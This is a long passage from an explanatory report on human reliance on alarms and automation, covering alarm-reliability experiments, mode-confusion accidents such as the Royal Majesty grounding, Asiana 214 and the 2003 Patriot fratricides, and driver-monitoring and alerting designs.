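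### Acting on an alarm and trusting silence

Joachim Meyer, a human factors researcher, distinguished *compliance*, which is acting as though there is a fault when an alarm sounds, from *reliance*, which is acting as though all is well when it is silent. One would expect false alarms to reduce compliance and missed faults to reduce reliance.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students. Each used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching for faults on a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. Half of the 80 trials had a fault. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm missed 80% of the faults, and the fourth group's caught every fault but also sounded on 80% of the fault-free trials.

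| Alarm | Response time on trials with a true alarm | Sensitivity (d′) in detecting faults |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 seconds on comparable trials | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 0.41 seconds | 3.20 |
| Missed many faults | 0.37 seconds | 2.61 |
| Gave many false alarms | 1.69 seconds | 2.04 |

False alarms reduced compliance so much that people who had them detected faults less well than people with no alarm at all, probably because those who had them checked the gauge before responding. Misses did not reduce compliance, since people whose alarm rarely sounded reacted to it as quickly as people with a perfect one.

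The false alarms seem to have reduced reliance as well. The alarm that produced them caught every fault, so people using it had no reason to check the gauge while it was silent. Yet even on trials when it stayed silent, they did worse at the joystick task than people with the perfect alarm, which suggests that they were looking at the gauge anyway. Dixon and colleagues plausibly explain that false alarms are conspicuous and annoying, so they may lower trust in the whole system, whereas people may not notice a miss until later, if ever.

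Results from other experiments are mixed on this second effect. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (2014) also found that false alarms reduced reliance, but Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, found no clear sign of it in four experiments with 256 people.

The stakes may explain some of the difference. Wiczorek and Meyer had 72 students search blurry images for the digit 3 with the help of an automated aid. Students whose aid gave many false alarms often rechecked images, whether or not it had reported a target, when the researchers described the job as cancer screening. They rechecked much less when the researchers called the same job tissue categorisation. If the stakes do explain the difference, false alarms would have the broadest effect where people most fear missing something, such as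 in hospitals and cockpits.

### Matching responses to reliability

People also adjust how often they respond. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) interrupted 138 students during a demanding task with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded at roughly the rate at which the alarms were true, which is called *probability matching*. The rest tended to answer all of the alarms or none.

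Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true works poorly when people can't tell which ones are true. Suppose 75% of alarms are true and a person answers 75% of them at random. That person will be right 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of the time, whereas someone who answers every alarm will be right 75% of the time. When only 25% are true, a person who matches will ignore three quarters of the real faults.

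Manzey and colleagues found a similar average pattern but a different explanation. They kept the alarm's hit rate and false-alarm rate constant and varied only how common faults were, so that between 10% and 90% of alarms were true. In the first experiment, the average response rate rose with the share of true alarms. But 35 of the 56 participants answered either nearly all alarms or hardly any, and much of the apparent matching came from averaging these two groups. When half or fewer of the alarms were true, 16 of 35 participants ignored more than nine in ten alarms. A hospital that knows only its average response rate might therefore not realize that some staff answer nearly every alarm and others almost none.

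In the second experiment, participants could take about eight seconds to check whether an alarm was true before responding. With this option, they rarely ignored alarms. Even when only 10% of alarms were true, participants checked almost all of them, though they got less done on their other task. Nearly doubling the checking time made little difference. When the researchers added a third task instead, participants with the least reliable alarm began to ignore it again, and 3 of the 12 ignored more than 90% of its warnings.

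The participants were students who faced no real danger, and they encountered far more faults in an hour than most operators do. Still, the results suggest that an easy way to check alarms can help people keep complying with them, and that it helps least when people are busy.

### Fewer, later and graded alarms

Priority levels are a common remedy, but their usefulness depends on which alarms are assigned to each level. The San Francisco monitors used three beeps for a crisis, two for a warning, one for an advisory and silent text for anything less. The hospital had set an alarm for a mostly harmless rhythm to "warning", although the manufacturer's default was a silent message. The alarm sounded 4,361 times in the month and was false 95% of the time, and even the true alarms required no treatment. After the study, the hospital made it silent. Another hospital had raised the same alarm to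 the highest level to make sure that nurses looked.

Delaying an alarm can prevent it from sounding for conditions that end on their own. According to Drew and colleagues, if the alarm for ventricular tachycardia had sounded only after ten seconds, 85% of the 168 true alarms would not have sounded. But waiting 30 seconds would have been dangerous, because all 12 episodes that lasted that long were life-threatening. They also cite an analysis in which lengthening a delay from 5 to 15 seconds could have cut alarms by 70%. It used stored data, so it could not measure how the extra ten seconds would affect patients.

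Designers can also suppress alarms for conditions that staff already know about. Drew and colleagues suggest that a monitor should signal when an irregular rhythm begins and ends, and stay quiet in between. Airliners hold back many less urgent alerts during takeoff, when a distraction could be more dangerous than the fault. Even so, *Enhancing Clinical Decision-Making in Pediatric Monitoring* reports that children's monitors still give many alarms that need no action, despite alarm delays, adjusted limits and patient-specific settings.

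AI filters try to recognise false alarms from the signal itself. In newborn intensive care, where up to 80% of alarms may be false, such filters have cut false alarms for a slow heartbeat by about 36% while still detecting 99.2% of real events, according to *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias*. If 80 of every 100 alarms were false, this would leave about 51 false alarms and 20 true ones, raising the share of true alarms from 20% to 28%. A nurse might not notice that improvement. No prospective study has shown that the filters make newborns healthier.

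Filters that also removed true but useless alarms would help more, but developers lack the data to train them. According to *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, no public dataset records whether each alarm led to treatment.

Companies in process industries such as oil refining use targets for the alarm rate. The International Society of Automation's standard treats about one alarm every ten minutes per operator as acceptable in normal running, or 144 a day, which a single hospital bed in San Francisco exceeded. The standard also reserves the word "alarm" for something that requires a timely response. That rule may be more useful than a rate target, because a plant can meet the target and still have mostly false alarms, and a low daily average can hide a flood of alarms during one serious fault.

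In 1988, Robert Sorkin and two colleagues proposed a different approach, the *likelihood alarm*, which indicates how probable a fault is instead of only whether the evidence has crossed a threshold. The design of an experiment by Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, illustrates the benefit. In one condition, an aid marked 38 of every 100 bags as dangerous, and 24 of those contained a forbidden item. The likelihood version flagged the same 38 but divided them into two groups.

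| Message | Bags flagged | With a forbidden item | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Danger", ordinary alarm | 38 | 24 | 63% |
| "Danger", likelihood alarm | 22 | 17 | 77% |
| "Warning", likelihood alarm | 16 | 7 | 44% |

The screener has a better idea of which bags to worry about, even though the aid detects no more than before. Wiczorek and Manzey's *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* found that people trusted likelihood alarms more than ordinary ones, complied with them more, and did better at both the alarm task and a second task. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk's *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* found that people made fewer wrong decisions with four-level alarms than with three-level ones, and fewer with three levels than with two.

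But in Zhou's own study, when the aid was right 90% of the time, people detected forbidden items less well with the likelihood alarm than with the ordinary one, and less well than the aid would have done alone. A hedged message may encourage people to overrule an aid that is usually right. Each group had only six people, so this is more a reason to test likelihood alarms further than to abandon them.

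### Which mode changes deserve an alert?

Besides reserving alerts for abnormal conditions and grading them by urgency, the FAA requires designers to prevent unnecessary ones.

Manzey and colleagues point out that airline crews normally have to respond to every alert from the system that warns of a collision with another aircraft. They recommend making a response mandatory when a miss would be much worse than a false alarm and people have no way to check the alert. This suits a collision alert because the system also tells the pilot whether to climb or descend. A mode change, however, has no single correct response, and usually the pilot should do nothing.

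A chime for every mode change would sound for the routine changes as well as the important ones. Its hit rate and false-alarm rate would both be 100%, so the formula for the share of true alarms reduces to *p*, the share of changes that matter. If 1 change in 200 required the crew to act, 199 of every 200 chimes would be unnecessary, and the crew couldn't tell the important one from the others by its sound.

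A more selective alert might sound only when the autopilot drops a mode that the crew had selected or armed and falls back to a basic one, as happened near Darwin. Suppose this alert sounded for 90% of the important changes and 5% of the routine ones. Only about 8% of the alerts would then be for important changes. To raise that share to roughly half, the designer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.5%.

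Pilots might tolerate a lower share of true alerts than nurses, because they can check a mode alert by glancing at the annunciator, while a nurse may have to walk to another bed. But in experiments by Manzey and colleagues, people checked alerts less often when they had more to do, and pilots are often busiest during an approach, when being in the wrong mode is especially dangerous.

A very good alert would create the opposite problem. The pilots who listened for the altitude chime instead of watching the altimeter were relying on its silence, and pilots could come to rely on a mode alert in the same way. They would then be less likely to notice the 10% of important changes that did not trigger it.

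## What do accidents show about missing and unnoticed mode information?

In June 1995, the officers of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on an alarm that stayed silent for more than 33 hours, and the ship ran aground. Accidents like this are a useful check on the simulator studies because the crews were doing their ordinary work. An investigation can also show whether the system failed to display its mode, the crew missed the display, or someone saw it and misunderstood it.

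### A one-second alarm

The *Royal Majesty* was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard. Its autopilot followed a programmed route, using positions from a GPS receiver to correct for wind and current. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) reports that the receiver's antenna cable came loose about 52 minutes after departure. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, a mode in which it estimated the ship's position from speed and heading alone, without accounting for drift. The next evening, the ship ran onto a shoal near Nantucket, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was, but nobody was hurt.

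The receiver indicated the change with a one-second beep and the letters DR and SOL on its screen, which meant that it was dead reckoning and had no valid satellite position. But the letters were very small, and the receiver was in the chart room behind the bridge console (NTSB, *Safety Recommendation*, 1997). The installer had not connected a louder external alarm, although one was available. The display on the console did not visibly change.

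To guard against bad positions, the autopilot kept its own dead-reckoning estimate and sounded a loud alarm if that estimate differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres, the NTSB reported. Once the receiver was dead reckoning too, neither estimate included the drift, so the two still agreed as the ship moved further off course. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but nobody had programmed the autopilot to check for this.

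The officers believed they were on their route. They plotted a GPS position on the chart every hour, so they probably used the receiver about thirty times without registering the letters on its screen. On the second evening, the chief officer saw a radar target about where he expected the first buoy of the Boston traffic lanes. He assumed the target was the buoy, though glare kept him from confirming this by eye. Lookouts later reported a yellow light and then several high red lights. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did not act on them. According to the captain, the second officer also said he had seen the next buoy, which was miles from the ship.

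The mode information was therefore absent from the console and easy to miss in the chart room. The officers noticed evidence from outside the ship but interpreted it to fit the position on the chart. The NTSB blamed their overreliance on the automation, their training, the design of the bridge system and the second officer's failure to act. It concluded that they would have learned of the fault soon after departure if the alarm had sounded until someone silenced it. That is convincing, because someone could have heard a continuous alarm without being within earshot during one particular second.

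The officers' accounts of their checks are less certain. The chief officer testified that at 17:00 and 18:00 he compared the GPS position with one from a separate radio navigation receiver and found them about a mile apart. If the ship drifted at a steady rate, they should have been 14 or 15 miles apart.

### An autothrottle on HOLD

On 6 July 2013, Asiana flight 214, a Boeing 777, was too high on its approach to San Francisco. The pilot flying selected flight level change mode to descend faster, but the altitude set on the control panel was above the aircraft, so the autopilot began a climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle. This switched the autothrottle to a mode labelled HOLD, in which it does not control speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change, according to the NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*.

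At 500 feet, the aircraft had just slowed to the correct speed of 137 knots, but its engines were idling and it kept slowing. The crew became aware of the problem at about 200 feet but did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer do so. It struck a seawall, and three passengers died.

The mode label was present but unnoticed. Details in the NTSB's *Operational Factors*, an investigator's presentation, may help to explain why. The pilot flying did not announce that he had selected flight level change, and the pilot monitoring was setting the flaps at almost the same moment. The other pilots may therefore have had no reason to expect that the autothrottle's behaviour was about to change.

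The pilots might have misunderstood the label even if they had read it. HOLD means the autothrottle leaves the levers where they are, but a pilot could easily think it is holding the speed. Asiana maintained that its pilots reasonably believed the autothrottle would keep the aircraft fast enough, KQED reported. If so, they needed a better understanding of the autothrottle as well as a more noticeable label.

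The airspeed was also displayed throughout, much as the control wheel was visible before the 1985 China Airlines upset. The NTSB attributed the crew's poor airspeed monitoring to expectancy, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. In its probable cause, the NTSB focused on how the crew flew the approach, but it listed inadequate descriptions of the automation in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training as contributing factors.

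Asiana argued that the design deserved more of the blame because the autothrottle should have maintained a safe speed in HOLD, and US and European regulators had already warned Boeing about the problem. The NTSB seems to have accepted part of this argument. ISHN's *Crew errors caused crash of Asiana Flight 214 in San Francisco* reports that the agency's recommendations included a review of the 777's automation design.

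### Steering from the next seat

On 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain was approaching Singapore in heavy traffic when its captain saw the helmsman struggling to control both course and speed. He ordered the crew to move throttle control to the lee helm, the next station on the same console. The crew accidentally moved steering control as well, according to the US Navy's 2017 report. The helmsman could no longer steer and reported that the steering had failed.

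The steering still worked, but control had moved to a different station. The transfer had also centred the rudder, which the helmsman had been holding slightly to the right to stay on course, so the ship began turning left. When the captain ordered a lower speed, the sailor at the lee helm slowed only the left propeller shaft, because the controls for the two shafts were not linked. The uneven thrust tightened the turn. The destroyer crossed in front of a tanker, the Alnic MC, and ten sailors died in the collision.

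The console's screens showed which station had control, so this information was also available. The crew believed the equipment had failed, and nobody recognised the actual configuration in time. An unexpected loss of control looks much the same to a helmsman whether a part has broken or a setting has changed, and the crew had only about three minutes to work out which had happened.

The Navy's report emphasised the crew's poor knowledge of the controls. The NTSB's 2019 report gave the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It also found that the touch-screen design made the crew's errors more likely. The crew had been using a backup steering mode, in which one station could take control without the other's agreement. The two reports largely agree about what happened on the bridge but differ in how far back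 they trace the causes.

### How a Patriot battery decides to fire

The US Army's Patriot system uses radar to find aircraft and missiles and launches interceptors to destroy them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US units fired in 11 engagements. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the other two destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members. These figures come from *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who helped lead its review of the accidents.

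A Patriot computer classifies each object the radar tracks by its flight path and other characteristics. It also sends a coded "friend or foe" signal, which friendly aircraft should answer automatically. Operators see the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review (2005). *Misclassification* occurs when the computer puts an object in the wrong category, such as labelling an aircraft as a missile.

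*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that what happens after the computer classifies an object as a hostile missile depends on two settings. The engagement mode determines whether the system needs an operator's approval to fire, and the launchers can be ready or on standby.

| Engagement mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | Launches if an operator authorises it |
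| Automatic | No launch | Launches unless an operator stops it |

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and misidentification is more likely. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used it against ballistic missiles that left too little time for a person to direct each step.

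### The Tornado

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March 2003 and had just begun to descend. A Patriot crew saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. The system sent the friend-or-foe signal and got no answer, so the crew fired. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives this account.

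According to Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), the battery was in semi-automatic mode, so a person authorised the launch. The British inquiry describes the battery's operation as "autonomous", meaning that it was working without full contact with its headquarters. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had poor information about which other aircraft were in the sky.

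Nothing in the public accounts suggests that the crew mistook the mode. They noticed the symbol and understood it correctly, but the classification behind it was wrong. A clearer mode indication would not have helped them, because they needed a reason to doubt the computer's conclusion, such as information about how broad its criteria were. The inquiry found that the criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, when they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.

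Feedback was probably missing in the Tornado, though. The inquiry concluded that the aircraft's friend-or-foe equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure, and that the cockpit might not have displayed such a failure. There was a procedure for returning without the equipment, but the crew could use it only if they knew the equipment wasn't working.

DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's equipment, described the launch as "perceived self-defense" within the rules and found no negligence. The British inquiry listed additional factors: the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the crew's training, missing identification codes at the battery and the planning of the aircraft's route.

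They also disagree on how long the crew had. The British inquiry gives about one minute, while Hawley (2007) gives less than ten seconds. The difference matters because the inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited for its flight path to change. A minute might have allowed a useful check, but ten seconds would have left time for little more than accepting or rejecting the symbol.

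### The F/A-18

Patriot missiles destroyed the F/A-18 on 2 April as it flew back to its aircraft carrier. A Central Command summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), and Hawley (2017) give different public accounts of what happened.

| | Central Command | Hawley |
|---|---|---|
| What the system detected | The F/A-18, which two batteries and a command centre took for a missile | A ballistic missile that did not exist, because of radar interference |
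| What the command centre ordered | The launch of two missiles | Launchers to "ready", as a preparation |
| Why a missile launched | The order | The battery was in automatic mode |

In Hawley's account, this was a mode error. After the Tornado was lost, commanders had told units to keep their launchers on standby so that people could check again before anything fired. Batteries could then stay in automatic mode without launching. When a missile appeared on the screen, the officer at the command centre wanted to be prepared and ordered the launchers to ready. Because the battery was in automatic mode, this had the same effect as an order to fire, whereas in semi-automatic mode the battery would have waited for approval.

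If this is right, the precaution taken after the first accident contributed to the second. It prevented automatic launches, but it also made a launch depend on two settings, and an officer thinking about one could forget the other.

The public accounts are not enough to say confidently whether information was missing, unnoticed or misunderstood in this case. They do not establish whether the officer's screen showed the battery's mode. Hawley writes that the officer either did not know that the battery was in automatic mode or did not remember what the order would do. The Army's inquiry reports and the full Defense Science Board report, which may contain the answer, are secret.

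It is also uncertain why the missile hit the F/A-18 if the system had fired at something that wasn't there. Hawley believes the missile's seeker found no ballistic missile and picked up the aircraft instead. Scharre says the reason is unknown.

In Central Command's version, the two batteries and the command centre became more confident because they all seemed to be detecting the same missile. But their agreement is weak evidence if the same classification weakness affects every battery. The autopilot and GPS receiver on the *Royal Majesty* agreed for a similar reason.

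### Hawley's diagnosis

Hawley traced the accidents to what he called *undisciplined automation*, in which designers automate functions without considering what this will demand of people. Operators had to handle whatever the computer could not, but nobody had properly established what those tasks were or whether people could do them. Operational tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified objects, but the crews' training did not cover this.

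Army culture made this worse. The Army's official inquiry described an emphasis on "trusting the system without question" and criticised training by rote drills. Units also tended to put inexperienced people in important positions. A 2003 Army briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), added that officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft.

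The other part of the diagnosis is poor vigilance. The general who requested Hawley's review described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A job like that is likely to produce a vigilance decrement, but the accidents are weak evidence of one. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado detected the symbol and responded quickly, but wrongly accepted the computer's classification. That mistake is closer to the complacency that Parasuraman and his colleagues studied than to missing a rare signal late in a watch.

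The evidence on training is stronger. In 2006 the Army tested new software meant to correct many of the problems, using crews who had completed their training sessions without reaching the required standard. Hawley (2007) reported that mistakes similar to those of 2003 were still far too frequent. This suggests that changing the equipment was not enough, though it does not isolate training as the cause, since the new software could also have been inadequate.

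### Displays, organisation and arithmetic

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, gave more weight to equipment. It found that the friend-or-foe system had performed very poorly and that Patriot, ships and radar aircraft did not share information well. It also judged Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software a poor match for the conditions in Iraq. Hawley later wrote in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that the battle management problems had more to do with how the whole chain of command worked than with the design of individual equipment.

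These explanations are compatible for the Tornado, because better identification equipment, narrower criteria or a more sceptical crew might each have prevented the launch. For the F/A-18, it matters whether the officer did not know that readying the launchers in automatic mode makes them fire, or knew it but forgot under pressure. Training could have taught the rule, but an officer who forgot it would have been helped more by a prominent indication of the mode or a system that required confirmation.

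The Defense Science Board also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (individual flights). The two mistaken engagements amount to one for every 20,500 sorties, but they were 18% of all Patriot engagements because there were only nine enemy missiles to fire at. Most alarms about rare faults are false for the same reason. A crew trained to trust the system because it rarely misclassifies an aircraft could still be wrong to trust it when it reports a missile.

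### The same automation in the Navy

Like the US Army's Patriot, the Navy's Aegis system can identify threats and fire automatically. In 2024, CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, compared the two systems to show how an organisation affects people's reliance on automation. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. The Navy gave people a larger role in the decision, with several sailors helping to identify each object even when Aegis was in an automatic mode.

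The comparison is informative, but it does not isolate the effect of organisation. CSET considers the systems very similar, yet its table shows that Aegis crews can switch on several kinds of automatic identification separately, whereas Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing. Some of the Navy's greater control may therefore come from the design of Aegis. Ships and Patriot units also have different crews and do different work.

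Greater human control did not prevent a worse mistake in 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes, which was equipped with Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. According to CSET, Aegis had correctly indicated that the aircraft was civilian and climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending. They were under extreme stress and were fighting Iranian vessels at the time. More scepticism towards the computer would have helped the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado, because they accepted a false classification, but it would not have helped the Vincennes crew, who did not take in correct information.

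Ships with Aegis still misidentify aircraft. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet in the Red Sea after someone identified it as an anti-ship missile, according to Air Force Times' account of the investigation, *Five minutes of chaos*. That error is not in itself evidence of confusion about modes. The approach to Darwin described in the Australian investigators' 2025 report is a better recent example of mode confusion, because the crew continued after the approach mode had disarmed.

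### What investigators know that crews did not

Investigators work back from the outcome to the indications that could have prevented it, which makes those indications look more obvious than they were. HOLD, for instance, appears routinely on a 777 during takeoffs and some descents. A reader of the accident report sees it as a warning, but to the pilots it was a familiar label that usually needed no response.

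The Army's inquiry into the F/A-18 recommended a formal reprimand for the officer at the command centre. It concluded that there had been enough evidence to stop the engagement after the missile launched. Hawley considered this an obvious case of *hindsight bias*, the tendency to see an event as more foreseeable once its outcome is known. Central Command eventually said that no disciplinary action was warranted. A fairer test would have been to give other officers the same information, mixed with real attacks, and count how many stopped the launch.

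Accident reports also leave out the crews who noticed. Suppose that 1,000 crews encounter a dangerous mode change with each of two displays. With the first, 900 notice in time, and with the second, 990 do. If every miss led to an accident, investigators would have 100 cases from the first display and 10 from the second, and every crew in both sets would have missed the change. Investigators could learn from these cases how each display failed, but not how often it worked, unless someone also counted the crews who noticed.

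The two mistaken Patriot engagements are well known, but public accounts do not include the number of times a crew saw a false missile and correctly held fire. Without that number, nobody outside the military can calculate how reliably operators caught the computer's mistakes.

A prediction made before an accident is less vulnerable to hindsight. In 1992, Hawley wrote a paper warning about the Army's reliance on automatic mode, and he later published it with two colleagues as *The Human Side of Automation: Lessons for Air Defense Command and Control* (2005). By his account, a member of the Army's investigating team told him that the 1992 version had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. This is impressive, but it is Hawley's own recollection, and warnings that come true are more likely to be remembered. His more modest general claim is that human factors specialists are very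 good at predicting what kinds of errors people will make with a system, but very weak at predicting when the errors will happen or how many there will be.

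## What can be changed besides the feedback?

If specialists can predict what kinds of mistakes people will make but not when, designers may do better to remove the opportunity for those mistakes than to display more information about them. Designers and employers can also check whether the system's supervisors are watching it, keep them busier, train them differently, or make a missed message less dangerous. Each measure has drawbacks, and some introduce new mode problems.

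### Removing the opportunity for error

A system with fewer modes gives people fewer to confuse. But the three-mode cruise control that Eom and Lee tested also made drivers press a button after each time they overtook, and most cockpit modes exist because pilots need them in some situations. Vertical speed mode, for instance, lets a pilot comply when an air traffic controller asks for a particular rate of climb. Removing a mode does the least harm when another mode does nearly the same job.

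A ban on all indirect mode changes would be too strict. Altitude capture is an indirect change, and without it pilots would have to level off by hand after every climb. The change from VNAV PTH to VNAV SPD is another, and it stops the aircraft from going too fast. Designers could instead allow only indirect changes that the pilot has armed or that prevent immediate danger, though the second kind would still surprise people.

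Designers could also make each input always do the same thing. If selecting an altitude only ever set a target, the aircraft at Bangalore would not have gone into OPEN DESCENT when the pilot selected a lower one. But a pilot who wanted to descend would then also have to engage a mode, a step that some of Sarter and Woods's pilots forgot. The change is still worthwhile near the ground, because an aircraft that stays level is usually safer than one that unexpectedly descends with its engines at idle.

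Finally, designers can block dangerous combinations of settings. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two crashes in early 2024, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary vehicle on a highway at night while BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system, was steering and controlling the speed. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked, and three people in the other vehicles died.

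The car in Philadelphia was travelling at 72 mph through a work zone with a 45 mph limit. It had a function that adjusts the cruising speed to the limit, but drivers could use BlueCruise without it, or turn it on and still choose to go 20 mph over. Drivers could also use BlueCruise with automatic emergency braking switched off, although neither of these drivers had done so. The NTSB recommended that Ford set stricter speed tolerances and require emergency braking to be on while BlueCruise is in use.

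A driver who dislikes the emergency braking would then have to give up BlueCruise too, and a car that keeps to the limit may be slower than the traffic around it. Blocking also depends on the car detecting the conditions it is in. Ford's map gave a limit of 55 mph for the work zone, so the car would have needed its camera to read the signs.

### Alerts for what a pilot has not seen

An alert for every change would annoy pilots who have already noticed it. Schwerd and Schulte, in *Situation Awareness Adaptive Alerting in an Aircraft Cockpit*, used eye tracking to give alerts only for changes the pilot had not looked at. Their software stored the value on each instrument when the pilot last looked there and compared it with the current value:

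D = 1 − e^(−|d|/c)

Here *d* is the difference between the two values and *c* is a difference that matters for the task. *D* is 0 when the pilot's information is up to date and approaches 1 as the information becomes outdated. With *c* set to 200 feet for altitude, *D* passed the threshold of 0.6 once the altitude had changed by about 183 feet. If *D* stayed above the threshold for two seconds, a synthetic voice said "altitude". *D* returned to zero when the pilot looked at the altitude.

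Ten certified pilots, half of them professionals, each flew two half-hour trials by hand in a fast-jet simulator. Gusts disturbed their altitude or speed about 3.5 times a minute. The pilots also had to follow a route, answer messages and deal with system warnings.

| What changed | Average time until the pilot looked, without alerts | With alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0.93 seconds | 0.83 seconds |
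| Speed | 1.25 seconds | 1.09 seconds |
| Route | 1.01 seconds | 1.70 seconds |
| New message | 7.93 seconds | 3.18 seconds |
| System warning | 3.96 seconds | 1.23 seconds |

The pilots usually looked before an alert could sound, so the main benefit was fewer very long delays. They also held their speed significantly better with the alerts. Their altitude errors fell and their route errors rose, but neither change was statistically significant. The trial with alerts always came second, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

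In Schwerd and Schulte's study, the software checked whether a pilot had seen a change, but not whether the change was a problem. Some pilots heard alerts while they were flying within their limits, did not understand why, and lost trust after a few such alerts. The researchers had not told the pilots how the system worked, and they recommend doing so in future.

The same method could cover mode labels, although this experiment did not include them. On the Amsterdam–London flights, it would have alerted pilots to the roughly 40% of mode changes they never checked. That is fewer alerts than a chime for every change, but most would still have been for routine changes. The method also assumes that a pilot who looks at a label understands it, so the nine pilots who looked at VNAV ALT and did nothing would have heard no alert.

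### Monitoring drivers

Cars with partial automation steer and control their speed while the driver supervises. Many also monitor the driver. Some detect small turns of the steering wheel, which suggest that the driver's hands are on it, and others use a camera to track the driver's eyes and head. If the driver seems inattentive, the car gives increasingly insistent reminders.

In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 people during their first month using Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation. At that time, Autopilot monitored drivers only through the steering wheel. Its warnings began with a message and a flashing light, then added beeps. If the driver still did not respond, the car sounded a continuous tone, slowed down, and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

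The drivers received 3,858 reminders, and 16 sequences ended in a lockout. Quartz reported that escalations fell by 64% between the first and fourth weeks, while initial reminders rose by 26%. The drivers had learned to respond faster, but they also spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things, so a manufacturer that counted only escalations would have wrongly concluded that they were becoming more attentive.

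In *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, the president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which ran the study with MIT, blamed the reminders, warning that they could train drivers to think that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds". Camera monitoring may not prevent this. *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* studied on-road use of cars from four makers, including a Cadillac that tracked drivers' eyes, and also found that warnings became more frequent over the weeks.

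Neither result shows that reminders are useless, because drivers might have looked away even more without them. Mueller and colleagues conclude from their data that if drivers can learn a system's limits so precisely, stricter limits could teach them safer habits.

The Fords in the two BlueCruise crashes had cameras and gave a first warning after the driver had looked away from the road for five seconds, but a brief glance back usually restarted the count. In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and after each look he glanced at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The system treated him as attentive because of these glances, although they were too short for him to notice the stationary car.

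In Philadelphia, the camera recorded the driver looking ahead, but she was probably looking at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators recreated her position in a similar car, the system classified a person looking straight at the phone as looking through the windshield. She was also impaired by alcohol, so inattention was not the only problem.

Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates car safety, has stricter requirements for its top ratings. A car must warn a driver who looks away for more than three seconds at a time, or for a total of ten seconds within a thirty-second period. The total resets only after the driver looks at the road for two seconds. The car must also detect a phone held near the top of the wheel. Since July 2026, the EU has required some form of distraction warning in all new cars. The United States had no performance standard for driver monitoring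 when the NTSB published its report in March.

The San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of his last 30 seconds, so the ten-second rule might have applied to him. But he had already received warnings 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, and another might have produced only another glance. This is an argument for escalating the consequences as well as the sounds.

### Keeping people involved

Another way to keep people attentive is to leave them part of the work. In some cars, the steering automation yields to a light push on the wheel, so the driver and the car steer together. The NTSB cites research in which this kept drivers more engaged, partly because the car drifted a little in its lane and drivers could tell that it was imperfect. However, the steering is less precise, and the method can't work in a hands-free system. It also requires the driver to take part. BlueCruise allowed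 small steering corrections, but the San Antonio driver was not touching the wheel.

Pilots can stay involved by sometimes flying manually. A US safety committee for private and other non-airline flying has urged pilots to practise this regularly and to know how to disconnect their autopilots quickly (Walsh, 2026, *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*). It warned that an autopilot can hide ice or a fuel imbalance, much as one hid the fuel leak in 1987.

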